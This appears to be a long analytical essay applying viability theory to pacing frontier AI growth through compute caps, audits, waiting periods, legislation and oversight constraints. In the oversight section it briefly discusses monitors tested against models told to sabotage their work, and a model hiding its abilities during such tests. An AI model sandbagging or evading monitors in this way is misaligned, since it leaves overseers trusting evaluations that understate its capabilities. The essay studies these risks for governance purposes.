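The braking rate and the uncontrolled growth both depend on which inputs someone can set. For each possible limit, a regulator needs to know who can set it, how quickly it takes effect, how low it can go, how well an outsider can observe it and which developers it covers. If a limit takes effect slowly, the stopping distance is longer. If it can't be lowered to zero, some growth remains uncontrolled. Observation errors use up part of the margin below the ceiling, and a developer the limit doesn't cover counts as an opponent.

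### Chips

A government can restrict sales of AI chips, and a company can stop ordering them, but the chips already in data centres keep working. A limit on purchases therefore mostly stops additions, and even these continue until suppliers and builders finish the orders they have. Epoch AI has estimated how long developers wait for computing capacity at different scales:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
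|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

These lead times act as reaction delays for a limit on construction. If a government stopped approving data centres today but let builders finish those already begun, new capacity would keep opening for one to two years. At 14 ECI points a year, capability would rise by 14 to 28 points in that time, and the invented ceiling of 200 is only 26 points above the record. After that, the stock of chips would stop growing, but research using those chips would continue.

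Lead times are more useful for bounding what developers can add in the near future, because developers can't install chips that factories lack the capacity to make. But a guarantee has to use the shortest possible lead time, not the usual one. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI considers one to two years typical. Epoch AI adds that political will, robots or better planning by AI could shorten lead times further, though it expects them to lengthen overall, by about a year for each tenfold increase in a company's compute.

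Even if the stock of compute is bounded, the largest training run can also grow by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, but that training runs could grow fivefold a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share. For example, if a company's compute grew 2.2-fold a year and training used one fifth of it at the start, training could grow fivefold a year for about two years before it used all of the company's compute.

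### Electricity and bandwidth

Electricity is easier to observe than computation, because every large site has a meter. It is also easy to cut. A site without power does no research, so cutting the power can stop growth there completely and almost at once, but it also stops everything the site does for customers.

Partial cuts are much less precise, because a meter can't show what the chips are doing. Suppose a company uses two thirds of its compute for research to improve its models. If its power supply fell by a third, the company could drop everything else and continue research at full speed. If the supply fell by half, research compute would need to fall by only a quarter. With a research elasticity of one half, research would slow by 13 per cent.

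Refusing new power connections works more slowly. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI expects AI developers to do it in two to three. In the meantime, companies can get more computation from the same power supply by replacing old chips.

Bandwidth limits affect some kinds of work much more than others. Manufacturers fix a chip's memory bandwidth when they design it, so a rule about memory bandwidth applies only to new chips. Network bandwidth matters most in large synchronised training runs. If the chips compute for 10 seconds and then spend 90 seconds exchanging results, they compute only 10 per cent of the time. If a better method needs an exchange only once in every hundred rounds of computation, they compute 92 per cent of the time on the same network. A network limit therefore weakens as training methods need less communication,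 and researchers have good commercial reasons to develop such methods. The limit also does little to slow small experiments or AI agents that write code, since both exchange relatively little data. Limiting bandwidth could slow one route to higher capability, but it can't bring growth to zero.

### How a company divides its compute

A company can move chips from research to serving customers without building or scrapping anything, so changing how compute is divided is much faster than changing how much there is. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might move chips this way for its own reasons. But outsiders can't see how a company uses its chips.

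*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a system of accounts to solve this problem. Each company would log every job its chips run, with the chip-hours used, the person or account responsible and, depending on the type of job, the model, code or data involved. It would convert chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours. AI classifiers and human staff would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and the company would estimate how much of its hardware was idle.

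Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, to include experimenting on algorithms, preparing training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI for these purposes. Research that helps both safety and capabilities also counts. They concede that they cannot draw a sharp line, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute that falls outside the definition.

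The company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them. Each report would include the estimated error, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of all the compute outside that category went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96 per cent of the time. If a hundredth did, a single sample would include one only 26 per cent of the time, but a year of fortnightly samples would almost certainly include at least one. Readers would still have to recognise the project from its description, which could be hard in borderline cases.

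Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. They would then like to see the reports in financial disclosures or under a dedicated regulation, where a false statement would have serious legal consequences. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every limit short of switching off the chips depends on such reports. For example, to enforce a rule about which models researchers may use, an auditor has to know which model each job runs and be sure the records cover all the company's compute.

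The second half of the proposal is a cap on the share of a company's compute used for capabilities work. In Dean and Larsen's example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent after the change, while the share for customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent and the share for other research from 4 to 11 per cent. In a post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and are "not very confident in any given detail".

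A simple calculation makes their estimate look plausible. Reducing the share from 66 to 15 per cent cuts research compute 4.4-fold. With an elasticity of one half, research would continue at 48 per cent of its former speed. But if the company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in his models, 15 per cent of the new total equals the original amount after about 13 months. A fixed share therefore keeps research compute below its original level for only about a year, after which it continues to grow. A permanent ceiling on research compute would require the share to keep falling.

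Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers some support for limiting research compute. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to increase their compute in proportion. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, whereas METR estimates 80 per cent. If he is right, a cap on research compute would restrict an input behind much of the recent speed-up, and the 15 per cent cap would slow research to 51 per cent of its former speed. But his argument rests partly on Anthropic's incentive to increase compute in this way, and the company's published figures don't settle whether it did.

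Requiring companies to use more compute for safety research slows capability growth only if that compute comes from capabilities research, so the requirement can't substitute for a cap on capabilities work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares two sources for the extra compute. New capabilities arrive later if a company takes it from capabilities research, but on the same dates as before if the company takes it from customers. A minimum for safety compute may still be a good idea for other reasons.

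### How far down the share can go

Lifland and colleagues describe two stricter versions. One requires a company to use at least 70 per cent of its compute for customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. Publication discourages the company from passing off capabilities work as safety research, because competitors could copy what it published. In the other, the government would also measure capability, perhaps with the ECI, and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast or too slow.

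The other version is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for customers. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require this now with almost no preparation. Of the proposals in the pacing debate, this pause is the closest to the STOP button in Marín and Chaudhary's theorem. Unlike the button, it would have to be carried out by auditors and company staff, and some progress might continue.

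How much research might continue depends partly on the audit. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic accounts would not be reliable enough if companies had strong reasons to misreport, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company reporting 15 per cent could be using 21, and its research would be 18 per cent faster than the cap was meant to allow. The effect on a pause is more serious, because a company reporting no capabilities research could still be using 6 per cent of its compute for it. If it had previously used 66 per cent, its research could continue at 30 per cent of its former speed.

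If capability growth slows in proportion to research, it would fall to 30 per cent of the present trend, or about 4.2 points a year on the ECI scale. Capability would then take about six years to rise from 174 to 200, or less if the company's total compute kept growing. A robust guarantee has to allow for every company exploiting the full margin of error, even though nobody expects that, so even a small auditing error can make the viability kernel empty and leave only an exit time. The audit would have to become more accurate as total compute grew, because 6 per cent of a larger stock is more compute.

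Critics of the proposal mostly doubt that it can rely so heavily on the category of capabilities work. Leicht grants that limits on inputs are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks companies could game them fairly easily. He would combine these limits with safety standards that companies must meet before continuing and with direct limits on the speed of progress. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather block the internal use of new models. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) responds that compute caps are about as good or slightly better, and that whichever is politically easier deserves support. It recommends using both if possible, because a cap slows research immediately, while a restriction on new models has more effect in the long run.

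### Waiting before using a new model

Anthropic began testing a restriction of this kind on itself at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. He proposed that US law require all frontier developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let an agency extend the period substantially. He thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human understanding or intervention, and the waiting period is meant to prevent that.

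The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the company's choice of a 14-day delay, rather than the recommended 60 to 90 days, to competing pressures from safety, investors and rival developers. Amodei described the shorter delay as an experiment that Anthropic might extend, and said that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next one. A delay also gives staff time to test a model before it can influence its successor. In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a nine-month version, which they point out would postpone the date on which AI systems became capable of sabotaging AI research.

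How much does a waiting period slow progress? Gan's growth equation can give a rough answer if the feedback comes from the newest model that researchers may use, instead of the newest model in existence. With a wait of w months, it becomes

F′(t) = θe^(ρF(t − w))x^ε

The permitted model is behind the newest by about wF′, which slows research by a fraction of about ρwF′. Adding this up between the milestones F = 0 and F = 1 gives a total delay of about ρw. Since ρ is ln 10 in Gan's calibration, a short wait delays the second milestone by about 2.3 times the length of the wait. The delay is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

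The next table shows numerical solutions to the equation with research compute held constant at half the company's initial total, assuming that progress before the rule followed the same equation without a wait.

| Newest model that researchers may use | Months until the second milestone |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 31.7 |
| 14 days old | 32.7 |
| 60 days old | 35.6 |
| Nine months old | 46 |
| Only models available at the first milestone | 81 |

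More detailed models give similar results. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. They find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, he estimates delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, and the estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. If the law applied only to large jumps in capability, a series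 of small ones might escape it.

The bottom row of the table is a freeze: researchers may never use a model above a set level of capability. With constant compute, progress then continues at a constant speed, because the feedback no longer grows. Capability still rises, so the viability kernel is empty even under this strict rule.

A waiting period rules out a finite-time blow-up, because it gives the feedback loop the minimum duration that Ord's argument requires. But it does little to limit the pace of growth. If each trip round the loop could double capability, a 14-day wait would allow 26 doublings a year, a 67-million-fold increase. A 90-day wait would allow four, a 16-fold increase.

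Critics who want a much larger slowdown are unimpressed by the 14-day rule. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return, and that no progress happens during each wait. Under these assumptions, the rule gains 84 days. He would prefer Anthropic to stop unilaterally. Lifland welcomes the waiting period and the chance to practise using it, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes careful developers can build it safely. They disagree largely about how much time safety research needs, which the growth equations can't resolve.

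Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called this very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates with his model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because a six-week delay can make a company lose its place in the race but do little to slow the field if researchers keep finding better algorithms to use in the training run when it starts.

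The company is also changing the supply of research labour. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. A company can make such moves within weeks, but their effect on capability growth is uncertain when AI systems do a rising share of the research.

### What the law would allow

These voluntary measures last only as long as the company wants them to. Guaranteeing that the limits hold even when developers would rather go faster requires giving someone else the power to set them.

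In early December, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

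Requiring a licence to release a model is a weak control on capability growth, because a developer can keep improving models it uses only internally, as Anthropic's unreleased models show. Under Amodei's proposed legislation, companies would also have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and the government could block either step. Lifland supports giving the government that power, but expects disputes over which models are too dangerous to be unavoidable because risk assessment is poor.

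The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing the control input that a viability calculation needs, since it would limit growth directly. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues. Even if Congress passed the law today, the ECI record would rise from 174 to 195 in that time at 14 points a year. With the invented braking rate of 14 points a year per year, the record would rise another seven points before growth stopped, reaching 202 and exceeding the ceiling of 200. If growth matched METR's estimate of the recent acceleration, the record would pass 200 before the limits began.

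Much of that delay comes from lawmaking and administration. Leicht worries that passing a bill may take longer than producing a new generation of models. Lifland and colleagues' pause would need little technical preparation, so a law could shorten the reaction delay by giving an agency emergency powers at once and leaving the detailed system for later. Some of the auditing capacity may exist before any law does. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, who could also check compute accounts if companies gave them access.

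### Which limits can stop growth

The limits differ most in what remains at their tightest setting:

| Limit | Delay before it takes effect | What can continue at the tightest setting |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips or data centres | six months to several years | research on existing chips |
| No electricity | almost none | nothing at that site |
| Low bandwidth | years for chips, less for networks | work that exchanges little data |
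| No compute for capabilities research | short, once auditors have access | work that auditors miss or that needs no compute |
| A wait before using new models | starts with the next model | research with older models |
| No new releases | almost none | development of internal models |

Only switching off the power or stopping all compute for capabilities research could plausibly bring growth to zero. Stopping research compute would be far less disruptive, because customers could keep using existing models. Whether it worked would depend on how well compute use was audited and on how far labour can replace compute in research. If labour can replace compute, some research would continue even under a perfect audit.

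The other limits can lengthen the exit time, sometimes by years, and several together can lengthen it more than any one alone. For instance, a cap on new chips would keep a fixed research share from amounting to more compute every six months. But unless growth falls to zero or fades fast enough, no combination of these limits can keep capability below a ceiling permanently.

Even a limit that stops growth completely does so only for the developers it covers. Suppose the best developer outside the rules is nine months behind and advances at the same 14 points a year, so its score is now 163.5. If every covered company stopped today, the outsider would reach 200 in 2.6 years, compared with 1.9 years for the leaders if there were no limits. The delay is exactly the outsider's nine-month lag, however strict the rules are for everyone else. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that,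 according to Amodei, US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

Outsiders might slow down too. Lifland and colleagues expect Chinese companies to make less progress if American ones stop producing stronger models to learn from and better algorithms to steal. If the outsider's growth halved, it would take 5.2 years to reach 200. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That may reassure a government worried about its lead, but the lead does not limit what uncovered developers can build.

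The number of developers not covered by the law can also grow without anyone moving abroad. Parekh notes that Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare small companies the cost of audits that few of them need today. But better algorithms will let developers with much less compute match today's frontier models, so a legal threshold based on training compute would have to keep falling to cover models of the same capability.

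## Several constraints at once: oversight, services and rivals

A government that limits AI capability will also want people to be able to oversee the systems in use, customers to keep the services they rely on, and the country not to fall far behind its rivals. Each aim adds a constraint, and a government that could meet any one of them forever may be unable to meet them all at once.

### Why separate kernels are not enough

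For two constraint sets K₁ and K₂,

Viab(K₁ ∩ K₂) ⊆ Viab(K₁) ∩ Viab(K₂)

A course of inputs that meets both constraints also meets each one, so the combined kernel lies inside the overlap of the separate kernels. The combined kernel can be much smaller than that overlap, because the inputs that meet one constraint may violate the other.

In the 24-state toy model, for example, the kernel for the ceiling has 20 states. A rule that speed must be at least 1 can, by itself, be followed forever from any state with such a speed. The two kernels share 14 states, but the kernel for both constraints together is empty, as it was when speed 0 was unavailable.

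Designers of automatic controllers face the same difficulty, as *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) notes. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives an exact test for conditions of the form cᵢ(x) + dᵢ(x) · u ≥ 0. If nothing else restricts u, one input satisfies them all at x exactly when, for all non-negative weights λᵢ,

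Σλᵢdᵢ(x) = 0 implies Σλᵢcᵢ(x) ≥ 0

The test requires a nonnegative remainder whenever a weighted sum of the conditions cancels the input. Let a be the share of compute that goes to capability research. If one rule requires 0.1 − a ≥ 0 and another requires a − 0.3 ≥ 0, adding the left-hand sides cancels a and leaves −0.2, so no share satisfies both. That conflict is obvious, but the test also finds conflicts among many inputs and conditions.

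*SOS Construction of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that when one controller keeps a system inside each of several sets, it also keeps it inside their overlap. A regulator therefore needs a single policy that works for every constraint.

### A fishery that must stay profitable

Fisheries provide a precedent that mathematicians have solved completely. Béné, Doyen and Gabay (2000), in *A viability analysis for a bio-economic model*, consider a government that wants to preserve both a fish stock and the business that depends on it. Their model is

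x′ = rx(1 − x/l) − qex
e′ = u, with u⁻ ≤ u ≤ u⁺

Here x is the stock, r its natural growth rate and l the largest stock the sea can support. The fishing effort e can be read as the number of boats, each of which catches a fraction q of the stock per year. The government controls only u, the speed at which the fleet grows or shrinks. The stock must stay above a floor, the fleet has a maximum size, and the sector must never make a loss:

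pqex − ce − C ≥ 0

where p is the price of fish, c the yearly cost of a boat and C a fixed cost.

The kernel is non-empty only if some combination of stock and fleet can stay constant without making a loss. This requires a large enough maximum fleet and fish that reproduce fast enough:

r ≥ 4pq²Cl / (pql − c)²

In an example with invented numbers, the sea can support 100 thousand tonnes of fish, and r = 0.5 per year. Each year, every boat catches 1 per cent of the stock and costs $200,000, and the fishery has fixed costs of $6 million. Fish sell for $1 million per thousand tonnes. The minimum r is 0.375, so the condition holds. The fishery can stay constant without a loss at any stock from 40 thousand tonnes, with 30 boats, to 80 thousand tonnes, with 10 boats.

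If the fleet can never exceed 30 boats, every state that meets the constraints is viable, and no regulation is necessary. With larger fleets, some profitable states are not viable. The next table assumes that the government can remove at most five boats a year.

| Boats | Stock needed to break even now (thousand tonnes) | Stock needed to avoid losses forever |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 35 | 45 |
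| 45 | 33 | 53 |
| 50 | 32 | 70 |

With 50 boats and a stock of 50 thousand tonnes, the fishery makes $9 million a year, but losses are already unavoidable. If the government waits until profits reach zero, the stock will fall from 32 to about 26 thousand tonnes before it recovers, even with the fastest cuts. Béné and colleagues call such a crisis reversible if the fishery can return to its kernel, and irreversible if the stock must first fall below its floor.

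In their model, avoiding losses already keeps the stock above c/(pq), which is 20 thousand tonnes here, and they set the stock floor no higher than that. A higher floor could conflict with profit. Suppose the floor is 85 thousand tonnes and the fishery starts with 90 thousand tonnes of fish and 10 boats. The government could keep the stock above the floor forever by removing boats, or avoid losses forever by leaving the fleet alone. It could not do both, because any fleet large enough to cover its costs eventually reduces the stock to 80 thousand tonnes or less. The starting state is therefore in the kernel for each constraint alone, but the kernel for both constraints together is empty.

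Béné and colleagues call their model stylised, and it leaves out uncertainty. Even so, a fishery manager knows far more than a regulator of AI would. Fish stocks have a natural maximum, and the economic model behind the analysis partly matches the histories of real fisheries. Inspectors can count boats, and an idle boat catches nothing. A limit also doesn't lead fish to reproduce more efficiently, whereas AI developers under a compute cap would look for better algorithms.

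### A ceiling that rises with oversight

A fixed capability ceiling may be stricter than necessary if people get better at supervising AI. Let o be the level of capability that people can reliably oversee, measured on the same scale as capability c. The constraint is then

c ≤ o + m

where m is a permitted margin. In an invented model, a company gives a share a of its research compute to capability and the rest to oversight, with growth in ECI points a year:

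c′ = 5 + 12√a
o′ = 7√(1 − a)

The square roots correspond to a research elasticity of one half. The 5 represents uncontrolled growth, which would leave the kernel empty under any fixed ceiling. The regulator can satisfy the constraint here because oversight can grow by up to 7 points a year.

But there is little room for capability research. Once c reaches o + m, the gap must stop growing, so 5 + 12√a can be at most 7√(1 − a). This requires a ≤ 0.025, so capability research can use at most about 2.5 per cent of research compute. At 2.5 per cent, capability and oversight both rise by 6.9 points a year. In this model, the present trend of 14 points a year in capability corresponds to a share of 56 per cent, and the gap widens by 9.4 points a year. A company that started 10 points below the limit could keep to that share for about 13 months before it had to cut to 2.5 per cent. If moving the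 compute took three months, the cut would have to begin 2.3 points below the limit.

Different values for uncontrolled growth give these results:

| Uncontrolled growth (points a year) | Highest share for capability at the limit | Growth of both capability and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6.0 |
| 3 | 9.3% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 6.9 |
| 6 | 0.7% | 7.0 |
| 7 | 0 | 7.0 |
| above 7 | no share is low enough | the gap always widens |

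The kernel is empty above 7. Below 7, the share varies widely but the permitted pace hardly changes, because oversight limits it. Better oversight research would therefore help more than extra compute for capability. If the coefficient of 7 rose to 10, the company could spend 13 per cent of its research compute on capability, and both quantities would rise by 9.3 points a year.

An audit would have to be very accurate to enforce a share of 2.5 per cent. Suppose a company could hide 6 per cent of its research compute, a margin similar to the one Dean and Larsen hope to achieve. Even if the company reported no capability research, capability could grow by 7.9 points a year and oversight by only 6.8, so the robust kernel would be empty.

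The people involved may also disagree about the model. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem for a lake. Farmers need to let some phosphorus into the water, while everyone wants the phosphorus concentration to stay low enough to prevent heavy algal growth. Committee members agree on the measurements and on what they can control, but may have different models of how the lake recycles phosphorus. Each gives a model to a trusted third party, who looks for states from which the lake can stay within the constraints even though the models conflict.

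AI companies could submit confidential growth models in the same way. If one company estimated uncontrolled growth at 5 and another at 6, a policy that was safe under both models would allow a share of 0.7 per cent at the limit. If a third estimated it at 8, no policy could be guaranteed safe under all three models. The group would therefore have to decide which models were plausible enough to count, and a company that wanted no limits might have a reason to submit an extreme one.

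### Can oversight have a score?

The constraint is meaningful only if capability and oversight can be measured on a common scale. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a similar gap between what AI can do and society's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. They treat the gap as conceptual shorthand because neither quantity has an agreed measure. They also warn that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

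One way to create a common scale is to define o as the highest capability score at which oversight passes a fixed test. For example, testers could tell models to sabotage their own work, and monitors would pass if they caught at least 99 per cent of the attempts. If monitors passed with every model scoring up to 165 and failed above that, o would be 165.

With this definition and no margin, the constraint c ≤ o does not depend on the units of the capability scale, because stretching the scale moves both scores together. A five-point margin would depend on the scale, since five points may be a small difference in one part of it and a large one in another. Making the test stricter would be a better way to add a margin than subtracting points from the result.

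The harder problem is that testers need models at least as capable as those they want to supervise. They can establish that monitors catch today's models, but not how well the same monitors would perform against a model ten points stronger. A model that hides its abilities during the test would also make oversight look better than it is.

Pachocki's milestones do not need a common scale, because each capability limit moves only when oversight passes a particular test. However, any growth that controls cannot prevent sets a deadline for each milestone. If the limits are 10 points apart and capability rises by 5 points a year under the tightest controls, researchers must reach each milestone within two years of the last.

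### Compute for customers

Suppose a company must also keep serving its customers. Let a, b and s be the shares of its total compute for capability, oversight and services, with a + b + s = 1. If the same coefficients apply to total compute, oversight grows at 7√b. To match uncontrolled growth of 5, b must be at least (5/7)², or 51 per cent. Services can use at most 49 per cent, even if the company does no capability research. The company could easily reserve 60 per cent for services if that were its only constraint, but adding that rule to the oversight constraint would make the combined kernel empty.

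Some pacing proposals would move compute to serving customers. Once automated AI research passed a risk threshold, the think tank IFP would encourage companies to shift compute and talent from the risky work to other uses, such as running existing models and developing new applications for them. In the invented model, this shift slows capability growth but does not improve oversight. Suppose a company gives half its compute to capability and a quarter each to oversight and services, and the gap widens by 10 points a year. If the company moves the capability half to services, the gap still widens by 1.5 points a year, whereas moving it to oversight narrows the gap by about one point a year.

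The stricter allocation that Lifland and colleagues describe, with at least 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, would also let the gap widen in this model. The coefficients are invented, so this result doesn't show that the proposal would fail in practice. But anyone who sets a minimum for services needs to check that enough compute remains for oversight.

A minimum amount of service is easier to guarantee than a minimum share. If services needed 60 per cent of the company's present compute, total compute would have to grow by 11 per cent to leave enough for oversight. At Gan's assumed rate of doubling every six months, that would take less than a month. The company would have to use the new chips for oversight, since using them for capability would widen the gap.

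### Keeping up with a rival

Let r be a rival's capability, and suppose a government refuses to fall more than k points behind. Together with a fixed ceiling C, this requires

r − k ≤ c ≤ C

No value of c satisfies both conditions once r exceeds C + k. If the rival keeps growing at a steady rate, however slowly, the combined kernel is empty, and tighter limits at home cannot change that. Both conditions can hold forever only if the rival stops growing at or below C + k.

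In the earlier example, the developer outside the rules has a score of 163.5 and gains 14 points a year, and the ceiling is 200. The constraints can no longer all be met after about three years if the government tolerates a lag of five points, or after two and a quarter years if it insists on a lead of five points.

Capability has more room to grow if its ceiling rises with oversight. If all the company's research compute goes to capability and oversight, both can rise by 6.9 points a year. The government can keep up indefinitely with a rival that grows no faster than that, provided it starts within both limits. If the rival grows by 14 points a year, any initial room eventually runs out.

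The rival may slow down when the leader does. In Gan's calibration, absorbing the leader's discoveries initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the same proportion applied to a rival gaining 14 points a year, its own research would contribute 2.7 of those points. Once the rival caught up with a paused leader, it would grow slowly enough to satisfy the oversight constraint, though it would still eventually pass a fixed ceiling.

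Alvarez and colleagues give three options for a system outside its kernel: relax the constraints, allow stronger controls or change the dynamics. Here a government could relax the constraints by raising the ceiling or tolerating a larger lag. Stronger domestic controls would not help, but an international agreement could change the dynamics by slowing the rival.

A government could also reconsider what counts as falling behind. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances receive less attention. A government concerned with overall national strength might accept a lag in model capability that would otherwise conflict with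 the ceiling.

### Whether more compute can make up for slower research

In a related piece for Forethought, Parrack argues that the United States can accept slower research while continuing to deploy AI, because its ninefold lead in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research. Other estimates of the compute lead are somewhat lower. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at about seven to one, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributed 77 per cent of compute capacity to the United States and 12 per cent to China, or 6.4 to one. RAND also considered the ability to deploy AI broadly an important American advantage.

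Parrack argues that pacing might not slow progress much in any case. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and more careful development might avoid such setbacks. Slowing down would also give companies time to protect their models and algorithms. Without better security, a rival could steal them and erase much of the American lead overnight.

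He argues mainly from the American advantage in compute, estimating that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. (With a research elasticity of one half, the figure is √3.5, or 1.87.) The American company could therefore match the Chinese company's pace with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

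Parrack calculates that if China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China. This assumes that only one American company does the matching. If three companies each matched China's research compute separately, the ratio would be 15.

Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute when the United States can't, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling is a serious concern because, as CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues, concentrated compute matters more than national totals. If the United States had nine times China's compute, divided equally among four companies, each would still have 2.25 times China's total and could do research 1.5 times as fast as a single Chinese project that used all of it. If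 export controls also failed and China's compute tripled, each American company would have only three quarters as much as the Chinese project.

CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if recent trends continue, which would favour the country with more of them. But Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which suggests that a smaller supply of chips might be enough for longer.

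The United States could accidentally lose its lead quickly. Freedom Frequency puts that lead at six to nine months, or 7 to 10.5 ECI points at the present trend of 14 points a year. If Chinese companies kept that pace while American companies slowed to the 6.9 points a year that oversight allows in the invented model, the lead would disappear in 12 to 18 months unless the United States noticed and responded sooner.

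More AI workers could partly make up for weaker models. As an illustration, if every 10 ECI points made a unit of compute twice as useful, a ninefold advantage in compute would offset a deficit of about 32 points. If the United States stopped at a ceiling and China kept gaining 14 points a year, China would open up that gap 2.3 years after drawing level. If the American compute advantage were sevenfold, China would need two years to cancel it out. Parrack therefore makes a good case for slowing down for a few years, which is closer to what he proposes than a permanent stop. A permanent ceiling would require the American compute advantage to keep growing, or the rival to stop.

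### Whether the limits could ever end

So far the question has been whether a regulator can keep to the constraints forever. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, also ask whether the regulator could ever stop intervening. They compare a system's default course, which it follows when nobody intervenes, with the courses that management makes possible. They then divide the possible states into regions, with names from a metaphor of people in a boat. Five of the regions matter most here:

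| Region | Prospects from an acceptable state | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | the system stays acceptable without management | oversight keeps up with capability without any rules |
| Glade | management can reach a shelter without breaking the constraints | temporary limits last until oversight has improved enough |
| Lake | management can stay acceptable forever, or reach a shelter by breaking the constraints for a time | only AI that nobody can yet oversee could improve oversight enough |
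| Backwater | management can stay acceptable forever but cannot reach a shelter | limits can stop growth, but it resumes whenever they end |
| Sunny abyss | the system eventually leaves the acceptable region for good | capability keeps rising towards a fixed ceiling under every limit |

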